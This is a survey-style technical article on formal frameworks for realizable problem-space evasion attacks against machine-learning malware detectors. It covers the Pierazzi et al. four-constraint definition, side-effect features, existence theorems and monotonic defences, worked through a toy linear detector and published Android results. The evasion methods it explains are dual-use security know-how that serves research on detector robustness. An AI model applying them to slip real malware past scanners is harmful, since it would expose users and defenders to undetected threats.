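# Formal frameworks for realizable problem-space evasion attacks

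## Why an evasive feature vector is not yet an attack

An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained classifier mislabel an input by altering the input but not the classifier. In computer security, the input is usually a real object such as a program, document or web page, and an altered version is useless to the attacker if it no longer does its job. An attack that produces a working object is called a realizable or problem-space attack. Researchers have proposed several formal frameworks that define the conditions such an object must meet, and the choice of framework can change how robust a detector appears.

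Learned detectors are in wide use. VirusTotal scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that these products combine signatures of known threats with heuristics and machine learning, which are meant to catch new or altered malware. Google (2026) reported that Play Protect, its Android scanner, checks more than 350 billion apps a day, and it describes the scanner's malware defence as backed by machine learning.

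Attacks on such systems are older than the current interest in neural networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter without making the message much harder to read. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards. In these test-time attacks, the attacker altered the emails given to an already trained filter. Tampering with the training data instead is called poisoning.

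### From objects to numbers

Much of the later work on malware takes its vocabulary from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). The problem space, Z, is the set of real objects that a classifier labels. Most learning algorithms need numerical input, so a feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector x = φ(z) with n entries. The set of such vectors is the feature space, X.

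The features that φ records vary widely between detectors. Drebin, an Android malware detector, represents each app as a long row of zeros and ones, each marking whether the app contains a particular permission, network address, API call (a request to the operating system) or similar component. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls Drebin's features the de facto standard in the field. The feature format that Joyce and colleagues released for Windows programs has 2,568 entries per file. Some are copied from the file's headers, some form a histogram of how often each byte value occurs, and some come from the hashing trick, which maps an open-ended list of items to a fixed number of slots, so two different items can share one.

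The classifier then uses a discriminant function h_i(x) for each class i to score how well the vector x fits that class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. A two-class detector can instead use a single score and a threshold.

A toy detector will serve as the example from here on. It has five binary features and computes

s = 2x1 + x2 − 2x3 − x4 + x5 − 1.5

and it flags an object when s is above 0. Features x1, x2 and x5 count as evidence of malice, x3 and x4 as evidence of innocence. The attacker starts with a malicious object whose vector is (1,1,0,0,0). Its score is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the detector flags it.

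### The attack on paper

An attacker who wants x to land in a target class t needs h_t(x) to beat the score of every other class. The attack objective measures how far x is from that:

f_t(x) = max_{i≠t} h_i(x) − h_t(x)

The function f_t(x) is the score of the strongest competing class minus the score of the target class t. When it is negative, the classifier assigns x to t. An attacker who wants a safety margin can require f_t(x) < −κ, where κ is a chosen confidence level. In the toy detector, the malicious class has score s and the legitimate class has a constant score of 0, so f_t(x) = s when the target is "legitimate".

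Pierazzi and colleagues took the objective from earlier work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists a similar one among seven candidates, but that version stops at zero, so moving an input further past the boundary does not improve the objective. Biggio and Roli think a security test should let the attacker go further. They argue that minimal changes are a good way to study how sensitive a model is, but that a real attacker with a given range of possible changes will use it to be misclassified with as much confidence as possible. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) also give a practical reason for going further, which is that a defender can slightly adjust the threshold to catch a sample that only just crosses the boundary.

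Changing x means adding a perturbation vector δ to it. Not every δ makes sense, so the attack comes with feature-space constraints, Ω, which are limits on δ meant to reflect what real objects allow. For images, Ω typically caps the overall size of the change and keeps each pixel within its legal range. For software it may say that certain features can go up but never down. The standard feature-space attack is then an optimisation problem:

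δ* = arg min f_t(x + δ), subject to δ ⊨ Ω

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The attack succeeds if f_t(x + δ*) is below 0, or below −κ if the attacker wants the margin.

White-box attackers know the feature mapping, the classifier and its trained parameters, so they can compute f_t themselves. Black-box attackers do not know the detector's internals and learn from its outputs on the objects they submit. The detector returns scores in the setting of *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) and only labels in that of McFadden and colleagues.

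The toy detector shows how much the answer depends on Ω. If Ω permits only one change, either clearing x1 or setting x3 gives s = −0.5. If Ω permits any number of changes so long as every feature stays 0 or 1, the minimum is s = −4.5, at (0,0,1,1,0). If Ω also forbids clearing features, a common rule for software, the minimum is s = −1.5, at (1,1,1,1,0). All of these are successful feature-space attacks by the definition above, but none of them yet involves a program.

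Sometimes an evasive feature vector is easy to turn back into a real object. Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on detectors of malicious PDF files in which each feature counted the occurrences of one keyword in the file's structure. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is fairly easy, so their Ω allowed only increases, with each count capped at 100. They set the detectors to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files. Against a white-box attacker, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that, like the toy detector, adds up weighted features) missed nearly all the malicious files after as few as 5 to 10 keyword additions. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to turn the modified counts back into files, but warned that it would not be for more complex features such as n-grams, which record short sequences of consecutive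 items.

### From numbers back to objects

To carry out a feature-space attack in practice, the attacker needs an object z′ whose features are exactly x + δ*. Finding z′ means inverting φ, but for software φ usually has no inverse. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

One reason is that some vectors correspond to no object. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of detectors that read a program's sequence of API calls, makes this point about executables. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) found the same problem with tools that guess who wrote a program from its coding style, where a vector can require a combination of syntax features that the programming language does not permit.

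Other vectors belong to many objects. The attacker needs only one of them, but cannot tell from the vector alone whether that object works. For example, shuffling the bytes of a working program leaves its byte histogram unchanged, but the file will almost certainly no longer run.

It is also hard to control how an edit to the program changes its feature vector. Quiring and colleagues observe that moving a single variable declaration a few lines down changes a series of lexical and syntactic features. They describe a dilemma between the problem space and the feature space, because the attacker can neither derive the program from the vector nor easily predict how an edit will change the vector.

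Even in the simplest feature spaces, adding a feature and removing one pose different problems. McFadden and colleagues describe this asymmetry in Android's binary features. Either change flips one bit, but turning a 0 into a 1 requires adding the corresponding code or permission to the app, while turning a 1 into a 0 may require removing something the malware needs.

Much of the early intuition about adversarial examples comes from images, where pixel features are easy to convert back into a picture. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, Biggio and colleagues turned each 28 × 28 picture into 784 numbers by dividing every pixel's grey level by 255. Multiplying by 255 and rounding recovers the picture, so an attacker who finds a good vector within the legal range has, up to rounding, found a picture. When a deep network computes internal features that nobody can invert, the mapping φ is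 normally still differentiable. The attacker can then pass the gradient, the rate at which the objective changes with each input, back through φ to find which pixels to alter and in which direction.

The usual limit on the size of the change, δ, also suits images better than programs. A doctored bank logo has to look right to the person reading the email, so it makes sense to require a small change. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that the victim of malware never looks at the bytes. The program can change a great deal and lose little of its value to the attacker, as long as it still works. The size of δ therefore doesn't show whether the program still works after the change.

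So what can the attacker in the toy example actually do? Suppose that the malicious function depends on whatever sets x1, which makes x1 a conserved feature in the language of some later models. Clearing it produces an innocent-looking vector and a useless program. Suppose also that the attacker has three transformations that work on the real object, each with a cost in effort:

| Transformation | Effect on the features | Cost | Vector after this change alone | Score |
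|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sets x3 and also x5 | 3 | (1,1,1,0,1) | 0.5 |
| B | sets x4 | 2 | (1,1,0,1,0) | 0.5 |
| C | clears x2 | 2 | (1,0,0,0,0) | 0.5 |

The attacker can set x3 only through A, which also sets the side-effect feature x5. The detector still flags the result, even though setting x3 alone looked sufficient for evasion. The best vector under the rule against clearing features, (1,1,1,1,0), is unreachable because no combination of A, B and C sets x3 without x5. That rule also excludes C, which clears a feature but is feasible here. An Ω written without knowledge of the real transformations can therefore allow infeasible changes and exclude feasible ones.

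With software, the attacker also tends to have no gradient to follow. A program cannot contain 0.01 of an API call, and the tools that extract features are parsers and counters, which are not differentiable. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the search for a suitable transformation cannot rely purely on gradients. Gimenez and colleagues go further, saying that the classical white-box methods, which follow the gradient directly, become impossible.

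That does not hold in general, because Scano and colleagues found a way to recover a gradient with respect to the transformations instead of the bytes. They record the effect of every available transformation in a matrix E, with one column per transformation and one row per feature. An entry is +1 if the transformation introduces the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it does neither. For a linear detector with weights w, the product wᵀE gives the effect of each transformation on the score, including its unwanted side effects.

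In the toy example, w is (2, 1, −2, −1, 1). The column for A has +1 in the third and fifth rows, so its entry in the product is −2 + 1 = −1. The entry for B is −1, the weight on x4. The entry for C is also −1, because C removes a feature with weight 1. Each transformation lowers the score by one point, as the table shows, although the weight on x3 is twice the weight on x4.

The method depends on knowing E in advance. Scano and colleagues could fill in E for Drebin by simple string matching, and they present this as a correction to earlier claims that estimating E is generally infeasible. However, E covers only the transformations the attacker already has, so it does not supply an inverse for φ that would build an object from an arbitrary vector.

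Pierazzi and colleagues counted roughly 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning over six years, and noted that many of the 40 never left the feature space. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) still runs all its attacks on standardised feature vectors, with a limit on how far each feature may move. Its success rate is the share of altered vectors that the classifier labels benign. This rate gives information about the classifier's decision boundary, but it does not show how many of those vectors correspond to an actual program. *PhantomCall* (2026) notes that a perturbed vector may not yield a valid executable.

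Working on real objects removes that doubt but raises others. Suppose an attacker combines some of A, B and C, and the score drops below 0, so the toy detector passes the object. The analyst still has to decide whether those three transformations fairly describe what an attacker can do, and what evidence would show that the malicious function survived. The formal frameworks differ in how much of this the analyst must state, and in what terms, before an altered object counts as an attack.

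## The four-constraint definition of a problem-space attack

Pierazzi and colleagues presented their framework at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020. It requires an attack's designer to specify four things: which changes the attacker can make to an object, which behaviour must survive those changes, what a human inspector must find acceptable, and which automatic cleaning steps the object must withstand. Whether an altered object counts as an attack depends on these specifications.

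The argument for the four constraints starts from the inconsistency of earlier work. Researchers had attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, Windows programs, Android apps and network traffic, and each team had followed its own idea of good practice. The attacks had much in common, but it was unclear how to compare them or which of their properties mattered. Suppose one team counts an altered PDF as a success if it opens in a PDF viewer, while another requires it to contact the same server as the original. Both may report a success rate of 90%, but they are measuring different things. Without knowing the conditions, readers can't rank the attacks or judge whether a real attacker would get the same result.

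Pierazzi and colleagues want analysts to set the conditions while designing the attack, because some weaknesses are otherwise discovered only afterwards. They cite Xu and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, where the presence of font objects in a file later turned out to have been critical to the detectors' verdicts, although fonts do not really indicate whether a file is malicious. A simple cleaning step could remove such a feature. Pierazzi and colleagues add that such brittle features are usually the first to change when a defender improves a model, so they consider an attack stronger if it does not rely on them.

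### Where the conditions came from

Parts of the declaration had appeared in earlier work. Biggio and colleagues, for example, had limited their PDF attack to adding keywords, which specifies the changes available to the attacker. Quiring and colleagues came closest to the full set. Their attack rewrote C and C++ source code so that attribution tools would credit it to the wrong programmer, and they limited the rewriting in several ways.

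The transformed code had to produce the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so Quiring and colleagues designed each rewriting rule to preserve behaviour as far as possible. The code also had to be readable and plausible, which ruled out junk code and syntax that normal developers would not use. This matters to an attacker who wants to frame another programmer, since any sign of tampering would make the framing less convincing. The attack also left layout unchanged. Formatting tools can easily change tabs and spaces, and Quiring and colleagues wanted to test the harder case in which the attacker cannot rely on such changes.

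Within these limits, the attack cut the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1% on code by 204 programmers. In a separate study, 15 participants found it hard to tell the rewritten code from unmodified code. Pierazzi and colleagues extended such conditions to any kind of object and turned them into a fixed list to be specified for every attack.

### The definitions

A transformation T: Z → Z maps an object z in the problem space to another object in that space, z′ = T(z). Quiring and colleagues had defined transformations as preserving semantics, so a rewrite that changed what the program does did not count as one. Pierazzi and colleagues impose that requirement separately from T, so their attacker can try a change that is usually safe and discard the cases in which it breaks the object.

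An attacker will often need several changes. A transformation sequence applies them one after another:

𝐓 = T_n ∘ T_{n−1} ∘ … ∘ T_1

The symbol ∘ means that each function takes the output of the one to its right as its input, so T_1 comes first. The order can matter because an earlier change may create or remove the place where a later one would apply.

The available transformations, 𝒯, are the changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make automatically. For a digital image, 𝒯 might allow any pixel to be set to any whole number from 0 to 255. For a program, it might allow adding code but not deleting it.

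For preserved semantics, the analyst supplies a suite of automated tests, Υ. Each test τ in the suite compares the original object with the altered one:

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦𝐓(z)⟧^τ for every τ in Υ

The expression ⟦z⟧^τ stands for the behaviour that z shows under test τ. The original and altered objects must behave identically in every test. A typical test for malware runs both programs on the same input and compares their outputs. Testing avoids having to decide full equivalence, which is undecidable, but it makes the result depend on the tests. Two programs can pass every test in Υ and differ in everything that Υ leaves untested, and if Υ is empty, every altered object passes. An analyst can also argue, as Quiring and colleagues did, that behaviour is preserved by construction because the permitted changes cannot affect it.

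Plausibility is checked with a suite of tests, Π, which people usually carry out by hand. A test π returns 1 if the object looks like an ordinary member of its kind and 0 if it doesn't, and the altered object must score 1 on every test. Each test in Π examines a single object, whereas those in Υ compare two, because a human inspector normally sees the altered object without the original. User studies can provide evidence of plausibility, and for software the analyst may again argue from how the altered object was constructed.

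The last element, Λ, is a set of preprocessing operators. An operator A takes an object and returns a cleaned version of it, as when a compression program smooths out odd pixels, a filter takes noise out of a recording or a program analyser deletes code that does nothing. These steps involve no machine learning and take place outside the classifier. The altered object is robust to them if

A(𝐓(z)) = 𝐓(z) for every A in Λ

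Taken literally, this condition is severe because the cleaning step must return exactly the object it received. An object would fail if the cleaner changed one irrelevant byte, even if the evasion still worked afterwards.

Together the four elements make up the problem-space constraints:

Γ = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ}

If a transformation sequence 𝐓 applied to z meets all four constraints in Γ, Pierazzi and colleagues write 𝐓(z) ⊨ Γ and call the sequence valid. Γ covers only what the attacker can do. They describe separately what the attacker knows about the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters.

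The feature-space constraints Ω follow from Γ, which is written Γ ⊢ Ω. If the attacker can only add code, a feature that marks the presence of some piece of code can go from 0 to 1 but not back, and Ω should contain that rule. Other parts of Γ may have no counterpart in Ω. For instance, an analyst may require an altered app to stay within the normal size range for benign apps, but no constraint on the feature vector can enforce this if the features do not record size. Γ is therefore at least as strict as Ω.

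Under these definitions, adding a transformation to 𝒯 can only enlarge the set of valid sequences, while adding a test to Υ or Π, or an operator to Λ, can only shrink it. A team can therefore raise its success rate against the same detector by testing less, and readers can detect this only if the team publishes its constraint set Γ.

### The optimisation problem

With these pieces in place, Pierazzi and colleagues define a problem-space attack as the following search, with t again the target class:

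arg min over 𝐓 ∈ 𝒯 of f_t(φ(𝐓(z))) = f_t(x + δ* + η)

subject to

⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦𝐓(z)⟧^τ for every τ ∈ Υ

π(𝐓(z)) = 1 for every π ∈ Π

A(𝐓(z)) = 𝐓(z) for every A ∈ Λ

The left side of the first line denotes the sequence of available transformations whose finished object has the lowest attack objective. As before, a value below 0 means the attack succeeds. The three lines under "subject to" exclude any sequence whose result fails a behaviour test, fails a plausibility test or changes under a cleaning step. A shorter version replaces these three lines with the single condition 𝐓(z) ⊨ Γ.

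The feature-space attack of the previous section searched for a vector δ. The problem-space attack searches over 𝐓 instead, so it does not need to invert φ. On the right side of the first line, x + δ* is the ideal feature-space attack. The drawback of searching over 𝐓 is η, the side-effect features, which are the further changes that come with making a valid object.

The definition doesn't specify how the attacker finds a good sequence of transformations. Pierazzi and colleagues divide the search methods into problem-driven, gradient-driven and hybrid. In a problem-driven search, the attacker starts with random changes to the object and uses the classifier's responses to choose later ones. Xu and colleagues searched this way for PDF files with genetic programming, which creates new variants from the most promising earlier ones. Quiring and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method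 from game-playing programs that explores possible sequences of moves and spends more effort on those that have gone well. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker calculates which feature changes would lower the score fastest, then looks for transformations that roughly produce them. This requires at least an approximate inverse of φ. A hybrid search makes heavy use of both methods. The three types differ in how well they work and in how much time and computing they need.

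### Γ for the toy detector

The toy detector and its three transformations now need a declaration of their own. Suppose that the malicious object is a program and that the analyst writes down the following:

| Element | Declaration |
|---|---|
| 𝒯 | Transformations A, B and C, each used at most once |
| Υ | One test: run both programs in a sandbox and compare the data they send and where they send it |
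| Π | One test: an analyst who sees only the altered program accepts it as ordinary |
| Λ | One operator: a tool that deletes code the program can never reach |

Assume first that every combination of A, B and C passes. Any single transformation still leaves the program detected, but any pair gives a score of −0.5, so the program evades detection. Applying all three solves the optimisation problem, producing the vector (1,0,1,1,1) and a score of −1.5. The costs of A, B and C do not matter, because the definition ranks valid sequences only by score.

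Now suppose that B works by adding unreachable code. The tool in Λ deletes that code, so the cleaned program differs from the altered one and every sequence containing B becomes invalid. The attacker still has A and C, which together reach −0.5. If the human inspector also finds the result of A suspicious, only C remains, and the detector catches the program at a score of 0.5. The detector is the same in all three cases, but an analyst who left Π and Λ empty would have reported an evasion with a margin of 1.5 points, whereas no evasion is possible once both are fully declared.

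### Earlier attacks in the same terms

Pierazzi and colleagues used their framework to describe eleven attacks, ten from earlier work and one of their own. The table below condenses their entries for six of the earlier attacks.

| Target | Available transformations | Preserved semantics | Preprocessing | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 | Limit on the size of the change | Not considered | Limit on the size of the change |
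| Text | Changes to characters or words | Look-alike characters and words of similar meaning | Not considered | Few edits; user study |
| PDF files | Adding or removing elements in the file's tree structure | Sandbox check for malicious network activity | Discussed, but not robust | File still opens in a reader |
| JavaScript | Transplanting equivalent structures from benign scripts | By construction | Robust to clean-up of inconsistent names | By construction, except with certain objects such as obsolete components |
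| Source code | Fixed set of rewrites that leave layout alone | By construction | Robust to reformatting | Survey of developers |
| Android apps | Adding and modifying code by transplanting it within the app | Installing and running each app | Not considered | By construction |

The image row helps explain why researchers on images could manage without such a list. A picture that has barely changed still shows the same thing and still looks normal, so a single limit on the size of the change is evidence for two conditions at once. With software, one condition can hold without the other. A program can keep its behaviour but look bizarre to an analyst, or look ordinary but no longer run.

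The malware attacks fared worst. The Android attack in the table, by Yang and colleagues, could change what an app did, and no one had specified which behaviour had to be preserved. Yang and colleagues reported failures after about ten or more modifications on average. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that evading Sec-SVM, a hardened Android detector, takes more than 50, so the attack would probably break an app before evading the detector.

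Rosenberg and colleagues attacked Windows detectors that read sequences of API calls. They verified that the original calls and their return values stayed the same, but their method added calls that did nothing and altered the program's table of imported functions in a way already associated with malware. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that program analysis could find both traces without machine learning. An older Android attack by Grosse and colleagues changed only single lines in the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. It could add permissions the app never used and classes it never defined, which a defender can easily detect and remove.

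These useful criticisms would be hard to see by comparing success rates. The comparison under the four headings also shows how much room they leave for interpretation. Pierazzi and colleagues list one attack on speech recognition as robust to MP3 compression and to added random noise. Both operations change the recording, so the attack cannot satisfy A(𝐓(z)) = 𝐓(z) as written. It satisfies the looser and more useful condition that the misclassification survives the cleaning step. Their plausibility column has a similar problem. For source code it records developers' opinions, while for PDF files it records that a reader program can open the result, which tests whether the file works and involves no human judgement about how it looks.

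### The Android demonstration

Pierazzi and colleagues then designed an Android attack to avoid the faults they had found. They assumed a white-box attacker who also had the training data, and justified this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Their 𝒯 contained only additions. The attack transplanted code from benign apps into a malicious one to give it more features that the detector treats as benign. The added code never ran, which was meant to preserve the malicious behaviour by construction. For Λ, they listed the clean-up steps the result had to withstand, such as removing redundant code, unlinked resources and instructions that do nothing. For Π, they argued that code from real apps is realistic by construction, and they restricted the number and kind of permissions the added code could bring, because early trials had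 added too many.

They also installed and started each altered app on an emulator. They called this a smoke test, meaning a quick check for serious damage that cannot cover every path through the program. They list it as evidence of plausibility when comparing attacks, but under preserved semantics when describing the attack procedure. Although the framework requires analysts to state their tests, its inventors did not settle which of these conditions the smoke test supports.

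The data covered 2017 and 2018 and came from AndroZoo, a large research collection of apps. It included 152,632 benign apps and 17,625 malicious ones. Pierazzi and colleagues labeled an app benign if no product on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and they dropped the rest. They split the apps at random into 66% for training and 34% for testing. Malware changes over time, and they wanted to be sure that any evasion came from the attack and not from that drift, so they didn't train on older apps and test on newer ones, as security researchers often prefer to do.

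The attack targeted Drebin, which uses a linear support vector machine, and Sec-SVM, which uses the same features but caps the size of every weight during training. The cap spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. It also reduced detection before any attack. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 (about 90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (about 69%). Pierazzi and colleagues ran the attack only on apps that the detector had caught, since the others already evaded it.

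The low-confidence attack stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as benign, while the high-confidence attack pushed the score further, into the range typical of benign apps. In all four combinations of detector and attack, every successfully built app evaded detection. For most apps, inserting the code took less than 100 seconds, and it never took more than about 33 minutes.

The figure of 100% leaves out apps that the team could not build. Their transplantation tool relied on FlowDroid, a research program for analysing Android code, which sometimes crashed or produced errors. The table shows how often it succeeded:

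| Detector | Low-confidence attack | High-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 89.5% | 85% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in the prototype rather than a theoretical limit. They may be right, but an app that was never built is not a realizable attack. Since every app that was built evaded detection, the percentages in the table are also the success rates over all the apps they tried to alter. The rates fall as the attack has to add more, so the difficulty of building a working app did give Sec-SVM some protection in practice. Builds failed much more often in a later re-test by Scano and colleagues, where the original code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM until they repaired it.

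Pierazzi and colleagues also conclude from the experiment that counting features overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM. Earlier evaluations had counted the features an attacker must change, and by that measure Sec-SVM is clearly stronger than plain Drebin. The experiment confirmed that evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but the apps that evaded it differed little on several software statistics from those that evaded Drebin. Most apps in both groups stayed within the normal range for benign apps. One transplanted piece of code can add many features, so a large change in the feature vector may be a modest change to the app. The build failures complicate this conclusion a little, because the statistics describe only the apps that built successfully.

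### The 2025 version

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) is a longer account published in *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security*. Quiring, whose work on source code had shaped the first version, joined Pierazzi and several others from the original team to write it. It keeps the general formalisation, the side-effect features and the proofs about when an attack exists. It reports experiments on about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, in which generating each evasive app took a few minutes on average.

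Their four constraints are now available transformations, preserved semantics, absent artifacts and plausibility. "Absent artifacts" replaces robustness to preprocessing. An artifact is a trace that the alteration leaves in the object, such as the pointless calls in the Windows attack by Rosenberg and colleagues. The change is partly one of name, since the 2020 description of the Android attack had already summed up Λ as a list of artifacts. But it also shifts the emphasis to the object itself. Robustness to preprocessing depends on which cleaning tools the analyst expects the defender to run, whereas a trace can reveal an attack even if no tool removes it.

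Cortellazzi and colleagues also added an evaluation of adversarial training as a defence for their detectors under several scenarios. In adversarial training, the defender generates evasive examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. With malware, the defender faces the same obstacle as the attacker, because following the gradient rarely leads to a feasible program. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) therefore worked in the problem space, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to try to harden a model from the pipeline of a well-known commercial antivirus product.

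A defender who uses adversarial training must therefore also choose a Γ, because Γ determines which examples the model learns from. Several members of the same research group cautioned in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) that researchers had used the method widely but had not properly explored whether it strengthens the vulnerable parts of a malware classifier while keeping its accuracy on ordinary data.

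Later evidence suggests that the choice of training examples matters a great deal. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared two kinds of adversarial training for detectors that adapt as malware changes. One used projected gradient descent, a standard feature-space attack that changes the feature vector step by step within a fixed limit, and the other used MalGuise, a problem-space attack. Each kind of training helped against the attack it used. Training on MalGuise added no robustness against the feature-space attack, and training on the feature-space attack gave no consistent gain against MalGuise. Quadrupling the permitted size of the feature changes during training did not reliably help against MalGuise either.

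## Side-effect features and the conditions for an attack to exist

Because of the side-effect features η, an attack that succeeds in feature space can fail once someone builds the object. An evasive object may therefore not exist even if an evasive vector does. Pierazzi and colleagues proved one necessary condition and one sufficient condition for an evasive object to exist. Other researchers search directly over transformations they designed to keep the object working, and in some cases they can compute the side effects before changing the object.

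### What the side-effect vector contains

In the 2020 definition, a valid transformation sequence 𝐓 gives the altered object the features

φ(𝐓(z)) = x + δ* + η

so η is the difference between the vector the attacker got and the vector the attacker wanted.

Pierazzi and colleagues explain where this difference comes from in software. To add the features δ to a program z, an attacker might take a piece of code o with φ(o) = δ and merge it into z. The merged program's features will often differ from x + δ. A new API call needs valid parameters and the libraries it depends on, and if o and z use the same name for different things, one of the names has to change. Each of these repairs can alter further features. The repairs depend on the receiving program, so the same code can produce different η in different programs.

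In the toy example, setting x3 alone corresponds to δ* = (0,0,1,0,0) and would give a score of −0.5. Transformation A also sets x5, so η = (0,0,0,0,1) and the actual score is 0.5.

η depends on the plan as well as on the object. Suppose the attacker had followed the rule against clearing features and aimed for (1,1,1,1,0), then applied A, B and C. The result is (1,0,1,1,1), so η = (0,−1,0,0,1). The −1 appears because C cleared x2 and the plan did not. Clearing x2 helps the attacker and is the whole purpose of C, yet it counts as part of η. An attacker who never computes δ* has no such difference. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give side effects as one of their reasons for working directly in the problem space.

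The size of η varies considerably between domains. Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks and put η at zero for images, speech, text and an attack that appends bytes to Windows programs. They put it near zero for source code, PDF files and Windows API sequences, and found it clearly non-zero for the JavaScript attack and both Android attacks, which all transplant code.

### The analogy with projection

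Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to projection, a standard technique in numerical optimisation. If an algorithm's step towards a better value leaves the permitted region, projection moves the result back to the nearest permitted point.

Their illustration shows two regions of the feature space. The larger one contains the vectors that satisfy Ω. The smaller one lies inside it, represents the problem-space constraints Γ, and consists of two separate pieces. A gradient-based attack takes x to x + δ*, a point that satisfies Ω but lies outside both pieces. The attacker has to move this point back into one of the pieces, and η is that displacement.

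The analogy explains why the finished object usually differs from the plan, but it isn't a method for finding that object. An ordinary projection requires a description of the permitted region, and Pierazzi and colleagues point out that nobody can write Γ as a formula. The nearest feasible vector may also fail to evade the detector. In the toy example, two reachable vectors, the original object's and the one produced by A, each differ from the planned (1,1,1,0,0) in one feature, and the detector flags both. The reachable vectors that evade detection differ from the plan in two or three features, so an attacker who chose the nearest reachable vector would miss them all.

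### How side effects change the attack's margin

An attacker may look for the vector with the lowest attack objective f_t among those that Ω permits. Pierazzi and colleagues call this a maximum-confidence attack. If Ω follows from Γ, every valid object has a vector that Ω permits, so no valid object can have an f_t below this minimum. Side effects can therefore reduce the attack's confidence but not increase it.

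If Ω only requires features to stay 0 or 1, the toy detector's minimum score is −4.5, at (0,0,1,1,0). The best object the attacker can build scores −1.5, at (1,0,1,1,1). Of the three-point difference, x1, which the malicious function requires, adds two points and x5 adds one.

This bound applies to the true minimum. Against a deep network, gradient descent may stop at a vector that is only a local minimum. An object built from that vector could score lower than the vector itself without contradicting the bound.

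A low-confidence attack stops just past the decision boundary, where side effects can go either way. For a linear detector with weights w and an attack objective equal to its score, the effect is easy to calculate:

f_t(x + δ* + η) = f_t(x + δ*) + wᵀη

The object evades detection only if the right-hand side stays below 0. In the toy example, the attacker plans to set x3 alone, which would bring the score to −0.5. The side effect adds 1, so the score ends at 0.5 and the attack fails. If A had set x4 as its by-product instead of x5, wᵀη would have been −1 and the score −1.5. Pierazzi and colleagues note that side-effect features follow no particular direction of the gradient, so an attacker cannot assume they will help.

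A larger planned margin can offset the side effect. If the attacker aims for (1,1,1,1,0), the planned score is −1.5. Applying A and B produces (1,1,1,1,1), which has the same unwanted x5 but still scores −0.5.

### A necessary condition

Theorem 1 states that a valid sequence can make z evade detection only if the feature-space attack has a solution under Ω. In other words, there must be a δ* that satisfies Ω and gives f_t(x + δ*) < 0. Pierazzi and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but the same argument also works forwards:

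1. Suppose that a valid sequence of k transformations makes z evade detection.
2. The first transformation changes the feature vector by δ_1, the second by δ_2, and so on. The finished object therefore has the vector x + δ†, where δ† = δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_k. This sum already includes every side effect.
3. The sequence satisfies Γ. Since Γ determines Ω, the total change δ† satisfies Ω.
4. The object evades detection, so f_t(x + δ†) < 0. At least one permitted vector is therefore evasive, and the minimum over all permitted vectors is at least as low.

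The theorem is most useful in its contrapositive form. If a defender can prove that no vector permitted by Ω evades the detector, then no valid object does either, and the defender doesn't have to examine the transformations one by one. A gradient search that finds no evading vector is weaker evidence, because it may have missed one.

Monotonic classifiers are one attempt to get such a proof. Their score never falls when an object gains a feature, so an attacker who can only add features cannot lower it. The toy detector becomes monotonic if the defender drops the two negative weights:

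s = 2x1 + x2 + x5 − 1.5

The original malicious object still scores 1.5, and no combination of A and B brings it lower. Even with C, which clears a feature, the score never falls below 0.5. The drawback is more false alarms. A legitimate object with the vector (0,1,1,0,1) scored −1.5 under the old detector and scores 0.5 under the new one. Pierazzi and colleagues report a similar tradeoff in earlier work by Incer and colleagues, whose monotonic classifier for Windows malware had many false positives and detected 13% less malware on average.

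Gimenez and colleagues later generalized this link by proving that monotonic models can produce detectors that are robust by design to the transformations in a stated threat model. They also proved the converse, that any robust detector can be broken down into a mapping to a latent feature space and a monotonic detector on that space. A defender who wants this guarantee therefore needs features on which a monotonic rule can still tell malware from legitimate software.

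Theorem 1 depends heavily on its third step, which requires Ω to admit every change that a valid sequence can produce. An analyst who writes Ω by hand may omit some of these changes. Suppose the analyst of the toy detector knows only about transformation B and writes an Ω that lets only x4 change. The best permitted vector is (1,1,0,1,0), with a score of 0.5, so no feature-space attack exists under this Ω. But the attacker can apply B and then C to reach (1,0,0,1,0), which scores −0.5 and evades detection. The analyst would be wrong to conclude that the detector is safe. Theorem 1 still holds, because this Ω does not follow from Γ.

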